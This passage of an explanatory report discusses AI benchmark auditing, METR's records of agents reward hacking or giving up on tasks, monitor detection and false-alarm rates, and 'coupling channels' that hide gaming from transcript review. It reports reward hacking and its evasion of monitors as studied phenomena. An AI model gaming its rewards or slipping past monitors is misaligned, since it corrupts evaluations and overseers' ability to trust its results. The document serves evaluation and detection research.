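*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach, Auto Benchmark Audit, to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. An AI agent read each task's files and assessed whether most of five experienced developers, given only the prompt, could write a solution that the tests would accept. It reported major issues in 25.7% of tasks and minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

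These are an AI auditor's verdicts, so the true share of faulty tasks could be higher or lower. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major issues and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for every flagged task, about 19% of tasks would have confirmed major issues. Issues that the auditor missed would raise that share.

Wang and colleagues also compared their results with fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench had proposed. Their auditor found 14 of the 21 issues behind those fixes, or 17 counting partial matches. The maintainers had not seen these findings, and Wang and colleagues describe the fixes as entirely independent of them. But the fixes came from the same set of repairs that Buchanan and colleagues had helped to produce with AI auditors. One of the models Buchanan and colleagues tested as an auditor was Claude Opus 4.6, which Wang and colleagues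 also used for this comparison. Some of the agreement may therefore come from similar models detecting similar issues.

One reason to rely on such comparisons, as Wang and colleagues point out, is that the experts who could say whether a task is faulty are often the people who wrote it, and the faults that matter are the ones they overlooked. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which audited two benchmarks that experts had already reviewed, also concludes that several rounds of expert checking may not be enough. It adds that experts still need to check the AI auditor's findings and that the severity ratings are not calibrated.

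Logs of real runs revealed problems that the task files did not. When Wang and colleagues' auditor also read logs of agents attempting the tasks on eight benchmarks, the share of tasks in which it found major issues rose by about 8.5 percentage points. Only about half of the major issues it found with the logs had looked major from the files alone. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found faults such as refusals and broken tool use when it analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests.

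If the logs show every agent failing a task, an auditor may blame the task when it is merely hard. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of almost 10% on SWE-bench Verified after removing flagged tasks, but this is only weak evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing hard tasks would raise scores even if nothing was wrong with them. They also report a test intended to rule out difficulty as the explanation for the extra issues found in the logs.

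Their audit also excluded benchmarks that assess evaluation methods, because they thought using one evaluation method to audit another would be circular. The 25.7% figure therefore doesn't cover benchmarks such as AuditRepairBench.

### What the records leave out

MALT also contains 8,229 runs that METR presumes are benign but has not fully reviewed. METR expects about 6% of these benign labels to be wrong, which would be roughly 490 runs, nearly three times the 171 unprompted cases it confirmed.

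Even the 6% is uncertain. METR bases it on the reviewed runs. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 97% of the benign runs in that set, but only four of the 8,229 unreviewed runs. Older models may hack or give up more or less often.

A collection like this can't show how common a behavior is, as METR acknowledges. Its researchers looked where scores were odd or suspicious words appeared, so dividing the number of cases by the number of runs would mostly measure where they looked. Some labels are also matters of opinion, because METR counts even failed attempts as positive, and it isn't always clear that an agent was attempting anything.

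METR's best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking and wrongly flagged 5% of other runs. Even with these figures, an alarm is hard to interpret without knowing how common reward hacking is.

| Share of runs with reward hacking | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 66% |

When reward hacking is rare, the monitor's alarms give a poor estimate of its base rate. If the monitor flags 8% of runs, the estimated share with reward hacking is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.87 − 0.05), or about 3.7%. If the false-positive rate is 7% rather than 5%, the estimate falls to about 1.3%.

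A better estimate requires people to review a random sample of runs, including those that look normal. If they review 300 and find no cases, the true rate is probably below 1%, provided they would recognise a case. Liao and Liang avoided a similar bias by taking the first 60 failures without checking whether any repair helped.

Coupling channels are hard to recognize. A reward hack can be visible in an agent's code, but with a coupling channel, the transcript may show only the patch that the selector submitted. Reviewers need to know what the selector was given, and ideally to rerun it without the evaluator's signal. Even a random sample of ordinary transcripts could miss every case.

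### Keeping new cases new

The cases that people do notice soon lose some of their value as tests, because developers use them to improve their systems. Huang, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns*, propose keeping three separate collections:

- a public regression set, which anyone can run to check that old failures have not returned
- a sequestered evaluation set, held by a reviewer outside the development team
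- incoming incidents from real use, which wait there until someone has judged what happened.

Once a hidden case has been used to guide a repair, Huang and colleagues move it out of the sequestered set, and the next evaluation needs fresh cases. Suppose a detector catches 70 of 100 hidden cases, and its developers study the other 30 and add a rule for each. It now catches all 100, but that score doesn't show how well it will do on new cases. It might catch 95% of them if the added rules are general, or barely more than 70% if the rules fit only those 30 cases.

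A hidden set can become unreliable with repeated use even if the developers never see a case. Suppose they submit 20 versions of a detector, each with a true detection rate of 80%, and the reviewer reports each version's score on the same 50 cases. The best of the 20 scores will average about 90% by luck alone. If the developers release that version and quote its score, they have used the hidden set to select it, and the score is inflated by the same winner's curse as that of the highest-scoring patch. The reviewer would have to hold back a second set to score the chosen version.

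Incidents are a natural source of fresh cases, but they enter the collection only if someone notices them, so the collection lacks the kinds of incidents that observers tend to miss. Developers may also read about an incident before the reviewer can turn it into a hidden test. The easiest cases to collect may therefore be the least useful for testing a detector on unfamiliar ones.

Whoever judges an incident also needs a good record of it. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations to establish facts such as which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards. For a coupling channel, the record should also include the candidates, the selector's input and the evaluator's version, so that others can repeat the selection.

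Huang and colleagues also want the versions of the cases, the model and the scorer recorded with every result. A new scorer starts a new series of measurements, and the reviewer should rescore old outputs with it so that a change in grading doesn't look like an improvement.

In a small test of ways to extract obligations from financial guidelines, a method that reviewed a list of candidate obligations scored 0.64, compared with 0.43 for a single pass. The ranking reversed when the same outputs were scored without credit for citing the right section of the source. The first method fell to 0.29, while the single pass stayed at 0.43.

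The three collections are still only a proposal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that in their own experiments with software agents, they chose faults "because the controls should address them". A sequestered set with an outside owner is meant to prevent this problem.
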